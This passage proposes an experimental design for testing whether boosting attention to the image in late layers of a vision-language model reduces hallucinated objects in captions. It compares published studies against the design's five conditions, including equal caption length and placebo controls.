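6. Let each version write new captions with greedy decoding, compare them at equal length, and report invented objects and object recall separately.

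The amount of attention that an edit moves in one head is

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lvert \tilde{a}_j - a_j \rvert$$

where $a_j$ and $\tilde{a}_j$ are the weights before and after. In the five-token example of PAI, $M$ is about 14%. Matching $M$ across layers is fairer than using the same α. The lowest dose should be the one that brings invented words up to the share that real words receive at the same position, because the explanation predicts that this much is enough.

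If weak late attention is the cause, boosting attention to the image in layers 28 to 32 should make words for invented objects less probable, leave the probability of words for real objects unchanged, and work better than the placebos. If the boost only makes the model more cautious, both kinds of word should become less probable. If the placebos work equally well, the benefit comes from disturbing the model in general. If boosting helps only in layers 1 to 19, that would fit an error in how image content is transferred.

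Published studies already meet parts of this design:

| Condition | Closest published tests | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | Sandhu and colleagues' token limits; Kim and colleagues' fixed captions | the limits still left captions of unequal length; Kim and colleagues edited the encoder |
| Greedy baseline | Sandhu and colleagues; Fox; Bendre and colleagues | none of them tests a plain boost to image attention |
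| Placebo of equal size | random heads (Sandhu and colleagues, Fox); random encoder tokens (Kim and colleagues); matched noise in decoding (Bendre and colleagues) | no placebo for a boost to image attention |
| Late layers against others | Jiang and colleagues' four ranges | the same α in every range, so unequal amounts of attention |
| Real and invented objects apart | Kim and colleagues' log-probabilities; Jung and colleagues' recall | not broken down by layer in the language model |

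None of these studies meets all five conditions. Kim and colleagues' encoder experiment has the closest design, with fixed captions, a random control and separate results for real and invented words. Repeating it with PAI's boost in place of the encoder edit, one range of layers at a time, would cover most of what is missing.
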